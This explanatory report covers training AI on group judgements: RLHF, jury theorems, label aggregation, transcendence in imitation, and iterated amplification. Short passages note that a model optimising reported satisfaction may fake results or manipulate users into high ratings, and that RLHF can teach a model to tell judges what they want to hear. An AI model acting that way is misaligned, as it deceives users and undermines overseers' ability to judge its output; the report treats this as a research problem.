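# Training AI on the Judgements of Groups of People

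## Demonstrations, judgements and groups as sources of training signal

An AI model learns from a training signal, which consists of the labels, examples or rewards that define good output for it. A computer can generate this signal automatically for some tasks, but people have to supply it for most useful ones. They can either do the task themselves for the model to copy, which is a demonstration, or assess what the model produced, which is a judgement. Either can come from one person or from a group, such as hundreds of contractors whose ratings a company pools, a panel that discusses a case before voting, or an assembly that negotiates a shared statement.

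Researchers train models on the judgements of groups partly because a group may be able to do things that no member could do alone, and partly because a model that serves many people should arguably reflect more than one person's opinion. Knowing what a model learns from one person helps show what a group could add.

### Learning from demonstrations

Training on demonstrations is called imitation learning. A survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), defines it as learning how to act by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. The field calls these agents "the expert", however many there are. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the model receives the situation the expert faced and learns to predict what the expert did next. Language models, which write text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, also fit this description. *Behavior Cloning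 is Not All You Need* (2026) treats their training text as human demonstrations that include typos and inconsistencies.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote the post. These summaries served as demonstrations, and a model was trained to predict each one from its post. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old who was about to cycle to the beach on his first date asked for tips. His own summary mentioned the beach and his terror but left out the cycling. The model wrote a similar summary, which mentioned the beach, a date with a girl he had met a few days earlier, and the question of what to bring.

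Copying tends to keep a model near the level of whoever it copies. One reason, according to Stiennon and colleagues, is that the training objective makes no distinction between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym. Another is that it pushes the model to reproduce careless summaries along with good ones. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this limit as a performance ceiling that remains even if the imitation is perfect.

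Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Transcendence*. Suppose several people each supply an equal share of the examples and the model learns them exactly. Its probability of giving any particular answer is then the average of the people's probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores and cannot exceed the best person's. If one person gets 60% of questions right and another 80%, the model's expected score is 70%.

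The proof assumes that the model gives each answer as often as the people did. Developers can instead lower the model's "temperature", a setting that makes it choose its most probable answer more often. A model that copies someone who answers correctly 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random will then be correct almost always. When the model copies many people, a low temperature acts as an implicit majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained one chess model on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300, and at very low temperature both played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The demonstrators' skill therefore tends to limit the model's, but copying at low temperature can remove their scattered mistakes, though not their habitual ones.

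### Learning from judgements

People can often recognise good work that they could not produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on that fact in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without anyone having to work out how to move its joints. The training used about an hour of human feedback, in which people compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long.

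*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) gives a more recent example, using physical robots. Operators steered the robots by remote control through three awkward tasks: carrying a plate of loose tomatoes, pouring wine into a held glass, and standing a marker upright on a table. They succeeded in at most one attempt in ten, though they could immediately say what had gone wrong. Success rose to 70–90% after an AI coding agent wrote software that filtered out failure-prone commands, without using a learned reward. The experiment is evidence that people can recognise failures in tasks they can't reliably demonstrate, but it doesn't settle how best to use that ability.

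The standard way to exploit it in language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, breaks it into three steps. Applied to summaries, they run as follows:

1. Train a model on demonstrations, so that it can write passable summaries at all.
2. Show people pairs of summaries of the same post, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict their choices. This second model is the reward model. It takes in a post and a summary and outputs a single number.
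3. Adjust the first model by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, so that its summaries get high numbers from the reward model.

The people in the second step are the judges. They never give a summary a number, so the reward model has to infer its scores from their choices, and it does this with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If summary A has score s(A) and summary B has score s(B), then

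P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a judge prefers A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

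Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the judge's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more. The 2017 experiments also allowed for a 10% chance that a judge had answered at random, because people make some errors no matter how obvious the better option is.

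Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the model for drifting far from its demonstration-trained starting point, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the judges saw. The resulting model's summary of the beach post mentioned the first ever date, the cycling and the nerves. This is a single example, chosen for being short, but the overall results also favoured training on judgements. People preferred the summaries of a small model trained on judgements to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations.

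A score of 50% would mean parity with the human writers, so the model trained to copy them did worse than they did, while the model trained on judgements did better. Length accounts for some of this, because the models trained on judgements wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their results by about five points, though the best of them still won about 65% of the time.

With RLHF, a model is no longer limited by how well people can demonstrate a task, but it is still limited by how well they can judge the results. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes RLHF's assumption that people can accurately evaluate what the model does as a fundamental limitation. Where they can't, a model may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

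### Tasks beyond one person

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. The table gives the paper's examples, with one column for tasks learned from labelled answers and one for tasks learned from rewards.

| Training signal | Source of the signal | Learned from labels | Learned from rewards |
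|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | A program can compute the answer or the score | Learning data structures | Playing games |
| Human | A person can demonstrate the task or judge the result | Image classification | Driving "well" |
| Beyond human | No single person can do either | Long-term prediction | Designing a transit system |

Developers now make heavy use of the top two rows of the table. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

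The bottom row is the hard one. Seeing how a city fares with a transit system designed by a model might take twenty years, and feedback that slow is nearly useless for training. An alternative is to train on a proxy that someone can measure today. Christiano and colleagues use the example of reported user satisfaction, which usually tracks benefit to society. But a model that maximises it hard enough may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

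They call such tasks "beyond human scale", meaning beyond the scale of a single human. Departments of many people do design city transit systems, for example. A well-organised group may be able to do or check things that no member could alone, which this report calls group-level capability. If so, the group's answers could serve as a training signal where no individual's would.

### Four things called a group

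The literature uses "group", "team" and "crowd" for arrangements that have little in common, and evidence about one often says nothing about another.

In the simplest arrangement, many people answer separately and someone combines their answers using an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or an average. RLHF is an example, though a less clear one than its number of judges suggests. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement, hired labellers because they lacked the time to compare everything themselves, and trained the labellers to agree with them. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The many labellers were therefore applying one small team's standard. The Bradley-Terry formula also gives each summary a single score and has no term for who judged it, so when judges really do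 want different things, training resolves the disagreement through an implicit voting rule.

People can also deliberate, which means they hear one another's reasons and may change their minds before reaching a verdict or agreeing on a text. Panels that discuss a case work this way, as do assemblies that negotiate a statement for a model to follow. Discussion can spread a fact that one member knows to the whole group, but it can also spread a confident member's error, which can't happen among people who never meet.

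In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of the model being trained, and the model then learns to match the answers they reach together. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. This imaginary team is the ideal behind amplification, and the same idea appears under the name HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a tree of copies in which each may pass subquestions to further copies. The copies all have the same values, so there are no interests to reconcile, but they also have the same blind spots.

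In practice, each step of amplification uses a person helped by models. Debate also gives a person help from models, with two models arguing for competing answers and a human judge picking the winner. OpenAI trained assistants to help people in a similar way by writing critical comments on a model's summaries, which raised the number of flaws people found by 50% on average.

These arrangements can be combined, but the combination may behave worse than its parts would suggest. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had human raters answer 3,957 questions of the sort that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. They grouped the raters into committees of three and took the most common answer as the committee's. Unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%, but they got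 different questions wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

The researchers then had Sonnet offer each rater up to three candidate answers with reasons. Overall accuracy barely changed, but on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was observational, so it doesn't prove that Sonnet's help caused the drop, but it suggests that people who have consulted a model are a poor independent check on it.

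### What a group knows and what its members want

Two easily confused questions apply to each of these methods. The first is whether the group knows more than its members, either because its answers are more accurate or because they cover things no member could work out alone. The second is whether the group's output is what its members want. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the other. A transit department might forecast passenger numbers better than any of its engineers could and still build a line that most residents oppose. The second question also doesn't always have a single right answer, since residents may want different lines.

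Much of the work on imagined copies and assisted judges sets aside the differences between people. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argue for experiments on debate with human participants, and say they will focus mainly on the values of one individual because the problem is already hard for a single person. They add that the group case matters too, and they expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about what is good even after ideal reflection. OpenAI likewise named the choice of whom to align AI systems to as a challenge but left it out of its discussion. This division of the research is sensible, but a good result for debate or amplification with one judge leaves the question of how to handle differences between people mostly unanswered.

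Part of that second question concerns the model's aims. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2017 and 2018 papers above, used the term "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021) to mean that an AI system is trying to do what you want it to do. By this definition, a summariser that leaves out the cycling because it misjudged what its user cares about may be fully intent-aligned but not very good at summarising.

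Intent alignment is also different from having good values. If a user asks for a summary that makes a colleague look foolish, an intent-aligned model tries to write it, even though a model with good values might refuse. A model with admirable values that overrides its user's wishes because it has a better plan is not intent-aligned.

Judgements of output are only indirect evidence that a model is trying to help, because a model that has learned what judges approve of can write the same summary and get the same score. Groups add another difficulty, because the definition needs a "you" whose wishes the model is trying to fulfil. Amplification and debate with one judge have an obvious candidate for this role. But when the ratings of a thousand people are averaged, perhaps none of them wants what the average favours, and then it is unclear who the "you" would be.

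## How pooling many people's answers can beat each of them

A group that votes on a factual question can be more accurate than any of its members, even if nobody discusses the question or learns anything new. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when this happens. The same reasoning supports collecting several people's labels for each training example.

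### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered choices between two options, such as convicting or acquitting a defendant. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem has three premises:

- One of the options is correct, whatever the judges think.
- Each judge picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is more than one half.
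- The judges' errors are independent, so knowing that one judge erred tells you nothing about whether another did.

If all three hold, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right (with an odd number of judges, to avoid ties). The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. For n judges the formula is

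P(majority right) = the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right.

| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the last column, where each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority is wrong exactly as often as the majority of better judges in the previous column is right. So when a question misleads most people, pooling a hundred labels gives the right answer much less often than asking one person.

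Labellers normally disagree to some extent, even when their pooled labels are excellent. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority will almost never be wrong. Yet Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that there will be at least two advisers on each side about 61% of the time.

### Where the premises fail

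Some questions have no correct answer. One reader may want a summary to mention the cycling, and another may want it left out. A thousand votes would give a more precise measure of what most readers want than ten would, but the majority's preference would be neither correct nor incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits jury theorems to decisions that can be correct or incorrect, and notes that it is controversial whether values and preferences qualify.

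The premise about competence may also fail on some questions, because a judge's 60% is an average over many kinds of question. The same person may do much worse when a lying witness seems honest. However, judges can be less accurate when there are more than two options, because the correct answer then only has to be the most common one. Judges who are right 40% of the time can still produce a good verdict if their errors are spread over several wrong answers.

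Independence is the hardest premise to satisfy. Secret ballots and keeping labellers apart don't guarantee it, because people who never meet may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. Labellers also usually work from the same instructions, and an ambiguous instruction can lead many of them to make the same mistake. Shared influences like these usually make errors positively correlated, which means that if one judge is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

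A natural fix is to consider only cases with the same shared influences. Once you know what evidence everyone saw, one judge's error no longer tells you much about another's. But in some of those cases the evidence will be misleading and most judges will be wrong, which violates the premise about competence. Dietrich (2008) argued that no single notion of probability justifies both premises at once.

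Suppose, for example, that the evidence is sound in three quarters of cases and misleading in the rest, and that each judge is right 70% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote among 3, 11 or 101 judges is right about 64%, 71% or 75% of the time. The small groups do nearly as well as independent judges would, but the group of 101 falls far short of the 98% that independent judges would reach. Adding more judges can't raise accuracy above 75%, because the majority in a large group will almost always be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

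The encyclopedia's preferred fix makes a weaker assumption, which this example satisfies. Judges' competence may fall below one half in some cases, as long as it exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. We can then still expect larger groups to do better than smaller ones, but we have no reason to expect huge groups to be infallible.

### How many votes a group is worth

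Statisticians have a formula for how much correlation costs. If one judge's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. If every pair of judges has error correlation r, the variance of the average is larger, at v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would vary by the same amount:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

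When r = 0, each judge counts in full, and when r = 1, the whole group is worth one judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges that compared pairs of answers. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.44, so the nine were worth about two independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99).

More judges of the same kind would hardly help. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, or about 2.3 votes here. Halving the correlation to 0.22 would make the existing nine judges worth about 3.3 votes, more than any number of additional judges of the same kind could achieve. Anyone paying for labels may therefore gain more from finding people who make different mistakes than from hiring more people.

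The formula describes the scatter of an average. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it gives the exact variance of the raw average only if all the judges' errors have equal variance. The formula also needs some care when the judges are voting. To estimate how often a majority is right, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats the correlated group as a smaller independent one. By that approximation, if nine judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 61% of the time with a correlation of 0.44, compared with 73% if they were independent.

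These are rough estimates. In the example with misleading evidence, the correlation is 0.125, so the 101 judges are equivalent to about seven and a half independent ones. Seven independent judges would together be right 71% of the time, while the 101 are actually right 75% of the time.

### Turning many labels into one

The simplest way to pool training labels is to give each item the label that most people chose. Developers can also use the share of votes to measure confidence, though it is often a poor measure. Suppose 14 independent judges, each right 70% of the time, split 8 to 6. The winning label has only 57% of the votes, but Sasahara and colleagues show that it has an 84.5% chance of being correct.

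Real crowds show the same pattern. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 datasets labelled by people and found that majority vote tends to be underconfident, meaning its labels are correct more often than the vote shares suggest.

Majority vote also counts a careless labeller as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating who is reliable without an answer key. In outline, it works like this:

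1. Take the majority label for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each person's labels with these guesses, and estimate how often that person gives each label when each possible answer is true.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer for each item, relying more on the people who now appear more reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

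When two answers are equally likely and a person is equally accurate whichever one is correct, the weight of that person's vote is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the person is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one vote from the first person slightly outweighs five from people like the second. Someone who is right only 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

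The method assumes that people err independently once the true answer is fixed. If several labellers share a mistake, they agree with one another and so appear reliable, and the method gives their votes more weight. Reweighting can't add independent evidence that the labellers didn't supply. Kohli tested the method on the nine AI judges. It scored 70.7% when the judges had to say how one sentence related to another, below the 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On a task with two explanations to choose from, it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%.

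Singer and colleagues also found Dawid-Skene overconfident, and a likely reason is that it counts correlated votes as separate evidence. Majority vote is underconfident, so they averaged the two methods' probabilities and then rescaled the result using items with known answers. Across the 39 datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for majority vote and 8.5 for the combined method.

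### Separating mistakes from disagreement

Majority vote and Dawid-Skene both assume that each item has one correct label. Suppose a fifth of labellers belong to a community that finds a certain phrase insulting, while the rest see nothing wrong with it. Majority vote discards the minority's answer, and Dawid-Skene may also rate the people who gave it as unreliable.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to avoid this with *NUTMEG*, which allows each group of labellers its own correct answer. It builds on MACE, a 2013 method which assumes that a labeller either gives the correct label or "spams", answering without regard to it. In NUTMEG, a labeller who is not spamming gives their own group's label. The method then works out which group labels and individual spamming rates best fit the data. Someone who often disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group can therefore still count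 as competent.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew every true answer. The data had 150 labellers, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the two groups disagreed on more items, the older methods became worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of each labeller's competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

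Recovering a small group's answers still took many labels. When a group made up 30% of the labellers, five labels per item were enough to recover its answers with 92% accuracy. A group that made up 10% needed more than fifteen labels per item for the same accuracy. The simulation assigned labellers at random, so many items had few or no labels from the smaller group.

In a downstream test, Ivey and colleagues measured how well classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted real people's answers. They used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people whose gender, age, race and education they knew. They compared each classifier's predictions with the spread of answers from each group, using labellers whose ratings they had left out of training. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions than majority vote, MACE or the unpooled labels. For offensiveness, the methods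 did not differ significantly.

So the benefit appeared on one of the two tasks. Ivey and colleagues think the demographic groups may not have differed systematically in what they found offensive. When they read the examples, they found plenty of other disagreements, such as whether an encouraging remark is offensive if it contains a swear word, or whether an unkind one is acceptable if it might be sarcastic. Sorting people by age or race won't capture those disagreements if they occur within groups rather than between them.

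Another option is to group labellers who tend to agree with one another, which requires no personal information. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that this classified sentiment, emotion and hate speech better than majority voting did, using 40 datasets in 18 languages. But the paper scored the results against majority-vote labels, so the improvement doesn't show that the classifiers represent minority views any better.

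Neither approach can determine from the labels alone why a group disagrees. If every member of a group misunderstands a piece of slang in the same way, NUTMEG will treat the misunderstanding as that group's correct answer. To find out whether people have different values or have made the same mistake, someone has to ask for their reasons or check the facts.

### Copying as a vote

Pooling can also happen inside a model that nobody designed to count votes, as in the chess models described earlier, where a low temperature acted as a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" for cases where the model's average score is higher than that of the best person it learned from:

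R(model) > the largest of R(person 1), ..., R(person k),

where R is the average score on the test questions.

As the previous section explained, a perfect copy can't score higher than the best person at ordinary temperature if everyone supplies an equal share of the examples. Zhang and colleagues show exactly when a lower temperature makes this possible. There is some temperature below which the model always scores higher than the best person if, and only if, a version that always picks its most probable answer does.

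Whether the condition holds depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose chess players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of four poor moves 15% of the time. A model that picks the most probable move then always plays the best one. If the players instead make the same blunder the other 60% of the time, the model always blunders. Pooling then makes the result worse, as it does in Condorcet's theorem when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

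Zhang and colleagues trained their chess models on games from the website Lichess. They gave the models the moves as text, with no picture of the board or list of the rules. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

The models with rating caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, and most of their improvement seems to come from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the chance of winning from a position by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders, since a weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one bad move.

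Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect failed at a cap of 1500 because the stronger players' moves were too similar. Extra random mistakes may explain why a player rated 1000 is weaker than one rated 1500, but they don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves did become less varied as the cap rose.

That is consistent with their explanation, though the comparison covers only three datasets. The models with the two lower caps both stopped at about 1500, so the limit might also come partly from such small models playing without a view of the board. Testing larger models could help separate these explanations.

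### Specialists and combined knowledge

Voting works best when everyone attempts the same question and makes different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can surpass the people it copies. They tested all three by inventing a large network of facts about fictional entities, creating simulated experts who each knew part of it, and training language models on what the experts wrote.

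In the denoising experiment, each expert knew about 20% of the facts and gave random wrong answers about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, but at ordinary temperature it was about as accurate as a single expert. The experts' errors rarely coincided, so the correct answer was usually still the most common one.

"Skill selection" applies when people know different subjects and write mostly about what they know. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an even mix of questions, both would score 60%. If each wrote half the text on both subjects, a model that faithfully imitated their text would also score 60%. But if each wrote 90% of the text on their own subject, the model would score 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%.

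No lowering of the temperature is needed in this example, because the two people no longer supply equal shares of the examples on each question. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a faithful copy can beat both only if

the average of (score of a − score of b) × (share from a − share from b) is greater than zero,

where the scores and shares are those for each question. In other words, whoever is better at a question must also tend to supply more of the examples about it. In their experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Real writing may not meet that condition, since people with little knowledge of a subject sometimes write a great deal about it.

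"Skill generalisation" means answering a question that none of the experts could. For example, one person may know who wrote a book and another may know where that author was born, while nobody knows both. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the individual facts and on 80,000 examples of combining two facts that the same expert knew. It then answered 34% of the questions that required facts from different experts, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple shortcuts. Phrasing the individual facts in more varied ways raised the figure to 37%.

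The model had learned nearly all the individual facts, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them. When it wrote out the intermediate step, such as the author's name, accuracy rose to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem back into skill selection, because at least one expert can now answer each step.

### Answers that nobody in the group can reach

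Pooling can make a model more accurate and more widely informed than any one of its sources, but voting can only select an answer that someone gave. Averaging numerical guesses can produce a number that nobody guessed, but it helps only if some guesses are too high and others too low. If everyone underestimates the cost of a tunnel, the average will also be too low.

Zhang and colleagues caution that their chess results, which come from removing errors, are no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. Abreu and colleagues' experiment on combining facts goes a little further, since no expert knew the combined answers. But the experts supplied every fact the model needed, along with many examples of how to put two facts together. The researchers say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

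Pooling labels for questions that are too hard for the labellers has brought modest gains so far. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) used small language models in place of people. They trained each new model with more emphasis on the earlier models' mistakes, so that the models would have different weaknesses. They then trained a larger model on the small models' combined answers to harder questions, and its results improved by up to 3.2%.

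If a hundred engineers each understand one part of a city's transit system and none of them can design the whole, they have no complete design to vote for. They would have to divide up the work and fit the parts together.

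## How amplification trains a model to match a team

Convening a team of engineers for every training example would be too expensive, so amplification replaces most of the team with copies of the model being trained. A person splits each question into parts, the copies answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. In the next step, distillation, the model learns to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model can then help with harder questions.

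### An imaginary tree of people

Amplification aims to match a team that could never exist. If someone called Hugh had a machine that answered every question exactly as he would if he had the machine, he would be consulting a copy of himself, who could consult another copy, and so on without end. Paul Christiano proposed this setup, called HCH, as a way to define what a person would conclude about a question with unlimited time to think.

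Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* has an example small enough to follow. Ought, a non-profit, imagines people who have 15 minutes each and need to work out 351 × 5019. They might split it like this:

1. The person at the top asks three helpers for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019.
2. The first helper asks a further person for 3 × 5019, gets the answer 15,057, and adds two zeros to make 1,505,700.
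3. The other two helpers answer 250,950 and 5,019 without asking anyone.
4. The person at the top adds the three numbers and gets 1,761,669.

The person who worked out 3 × 5019 did so without seeing the original question. One person could do the whole multiplication alone, but the same approach might work for questions too big for one person. Christiano and colleagues sketch how people could use a tree to compare two designs for a transit system. The person at the top asks which design is more useful, which costs less, and what might go wrong with each. Whoever receives the question about cost asks what similar projects cost to build, what maintenance would cost, and how to weigh immediate costs against later ones.

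Such trees grow quickly. If everyone above the bottom level asks five subquestions and there are four levels below the top, the number of people is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781.

At 15 minutes each, the people in this tree would together spend about 195 hours on one question. A tree with ten levels below the top would need more than 12 million people. HCH has no depth limit, so any real version has to add one. Ought suggests a budget of consultations. Each person who asks a subquestion decides how much of their remaining budget the helper may use, and the helper returns whatever is left.

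### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues designed their 2018 training method to approximate such a tree without assembling it. They write H for the person, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the system made up of H and several copies of X. To answer a question, H asks X a subquestion, reads the answer, asks another, and writes a final answer after a fixed number of subquestions. X then learns to predict that final answer from the original question alone.

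Training X takes far more examples than a person could supply, so the researchers add a second model, H', that imitates H. It learns which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers. H' doesn't have to learn to solve whole problems by itself, so it should need fewer examples than X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the computer records every subquestion, every answer from X and H's final answer.
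2. H' trains on these records to predict what H would do.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. This composite is Amplify^H'(X).
4. X trains on those questions and their final answers.

The processes have to overlap because X keeps changing. Otherwise, H' might learn only how H responds to the nonsense X produces at the start, and then be unable to handle good answers.

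We can more easily see why the loop works if we pretend that training happens in separate rounds, H asks five subquestions per question, and X learns to imitate the composite perfectly.

| Round | X at the start | What the composite amounts to | X at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers at random | H alone, since X is no help | Imitates 1 person |
| 2 | Imitates 1 person | H and 5 helpers, or 6 people | Imitates 6 people |
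| 3 | Imitates 6 people | H and 5 teams of 6, or 31 people | Imitates 31 people |

A fourth round would bring the team to 156 people and a fifth to 781, the size of the tree above, though H never consults more than five copies about a question. A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a post summarising Christiano's scheme, does the same calculation with two copies per round and gets a team of 2^n − 1 people after n rounds.

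In the first round of the transit example, X might learn to judge whether a station is within walking distance of a school. In the second, H could combine several such answers to judge how well a route serves families, and X would learn to make that judgement directly. In the third, H could use X's judgements about routes to compare whole designs.

The loop can only keep improving X if H and several copies of X do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from their answers. The copies can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. X needs practice on the subquestions as well as the questions that people care about, so the developer has to choose training questions that cover both.

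AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned in a similar way. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a slow search uses the suggestions to look further ahead and choose a better move. The network then learns to suggest that move without the search. The rules of Go determine who has won, but amplification has no such external check, so the standard for a good answer comes entirely from how H splits questions and combines the answers. If H decides that a cheaper transit system isn't worth longer journeys for night workers, X learns that value judgement along with the facts.

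### Why the finished model need not split questions

X learns only from questions and final answers, not from the subquestions that led to those answers. It may therefore learn a completely different method, such as a shortcut that handles the whole problem at once. Christiano and colleagues split questions only to generate training data, and the composite splits each question just once and leaves the rest to X.

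They consider this freedom important because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than looking at it as a whole. The drawback is that the finished model may give an answer with no record of how it got there, whereas an inspector could check a tree's work by reading its subquestions and answers. Even if every step in the tree was sensible, the model's own method may not be.

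### Five tasks and no people

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles that a computer can solve, with a hand-written algorithm instead of a person playing the role of H. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, explains the method in terms of people who demonstrate small tasks and split up larger ones. It says OpenAI had not yet tried this with a person, because that would introduce complications.

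| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after several identical shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by earlier variables? | Find the two earlier values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
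| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries that match a pattern with blanks add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

The first task is like tracking people among 64 numbered seats, with a rule that sets where the person in each seat moves next. One question might be where someone in seat 5 will be after 13 moves. The algorithm uses X to find where that person will be after 6 moves, uses X again to find where 6 more moves lead from there, and looks up the last move. Questions about two or three moves need only look-ups, so X can learn those first. The composite can then answer questions about four to seven moves, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

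In the shortest-path task, the composite can also improve on X's guesses. The algorithm queries X for the first step and gets an alternative, either by querying X again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. If both are possible first steps, it queries X to find which is closer to the destination and keeps that one.

In all five tasks, the algorithm always received correct answers to the most basic questions, such as where a single move leads. X had access to the whole puzzle, but the algorithm never did.

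For comparison, the researchers trained other models on the correct answers. The models trained by amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question, because the composite had to work out each answer before X could learn from it.

The two methods differed far more in how much outside help they needed. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of them. Amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, which Christiano and colleagues describe as tens of thousands of examples. In a real application people would have to supply those examples, so needing hundreds of times fewer matters. X didn't learn from fewer answers, because the composite generated the ones that someone would otherwise have had to provide.

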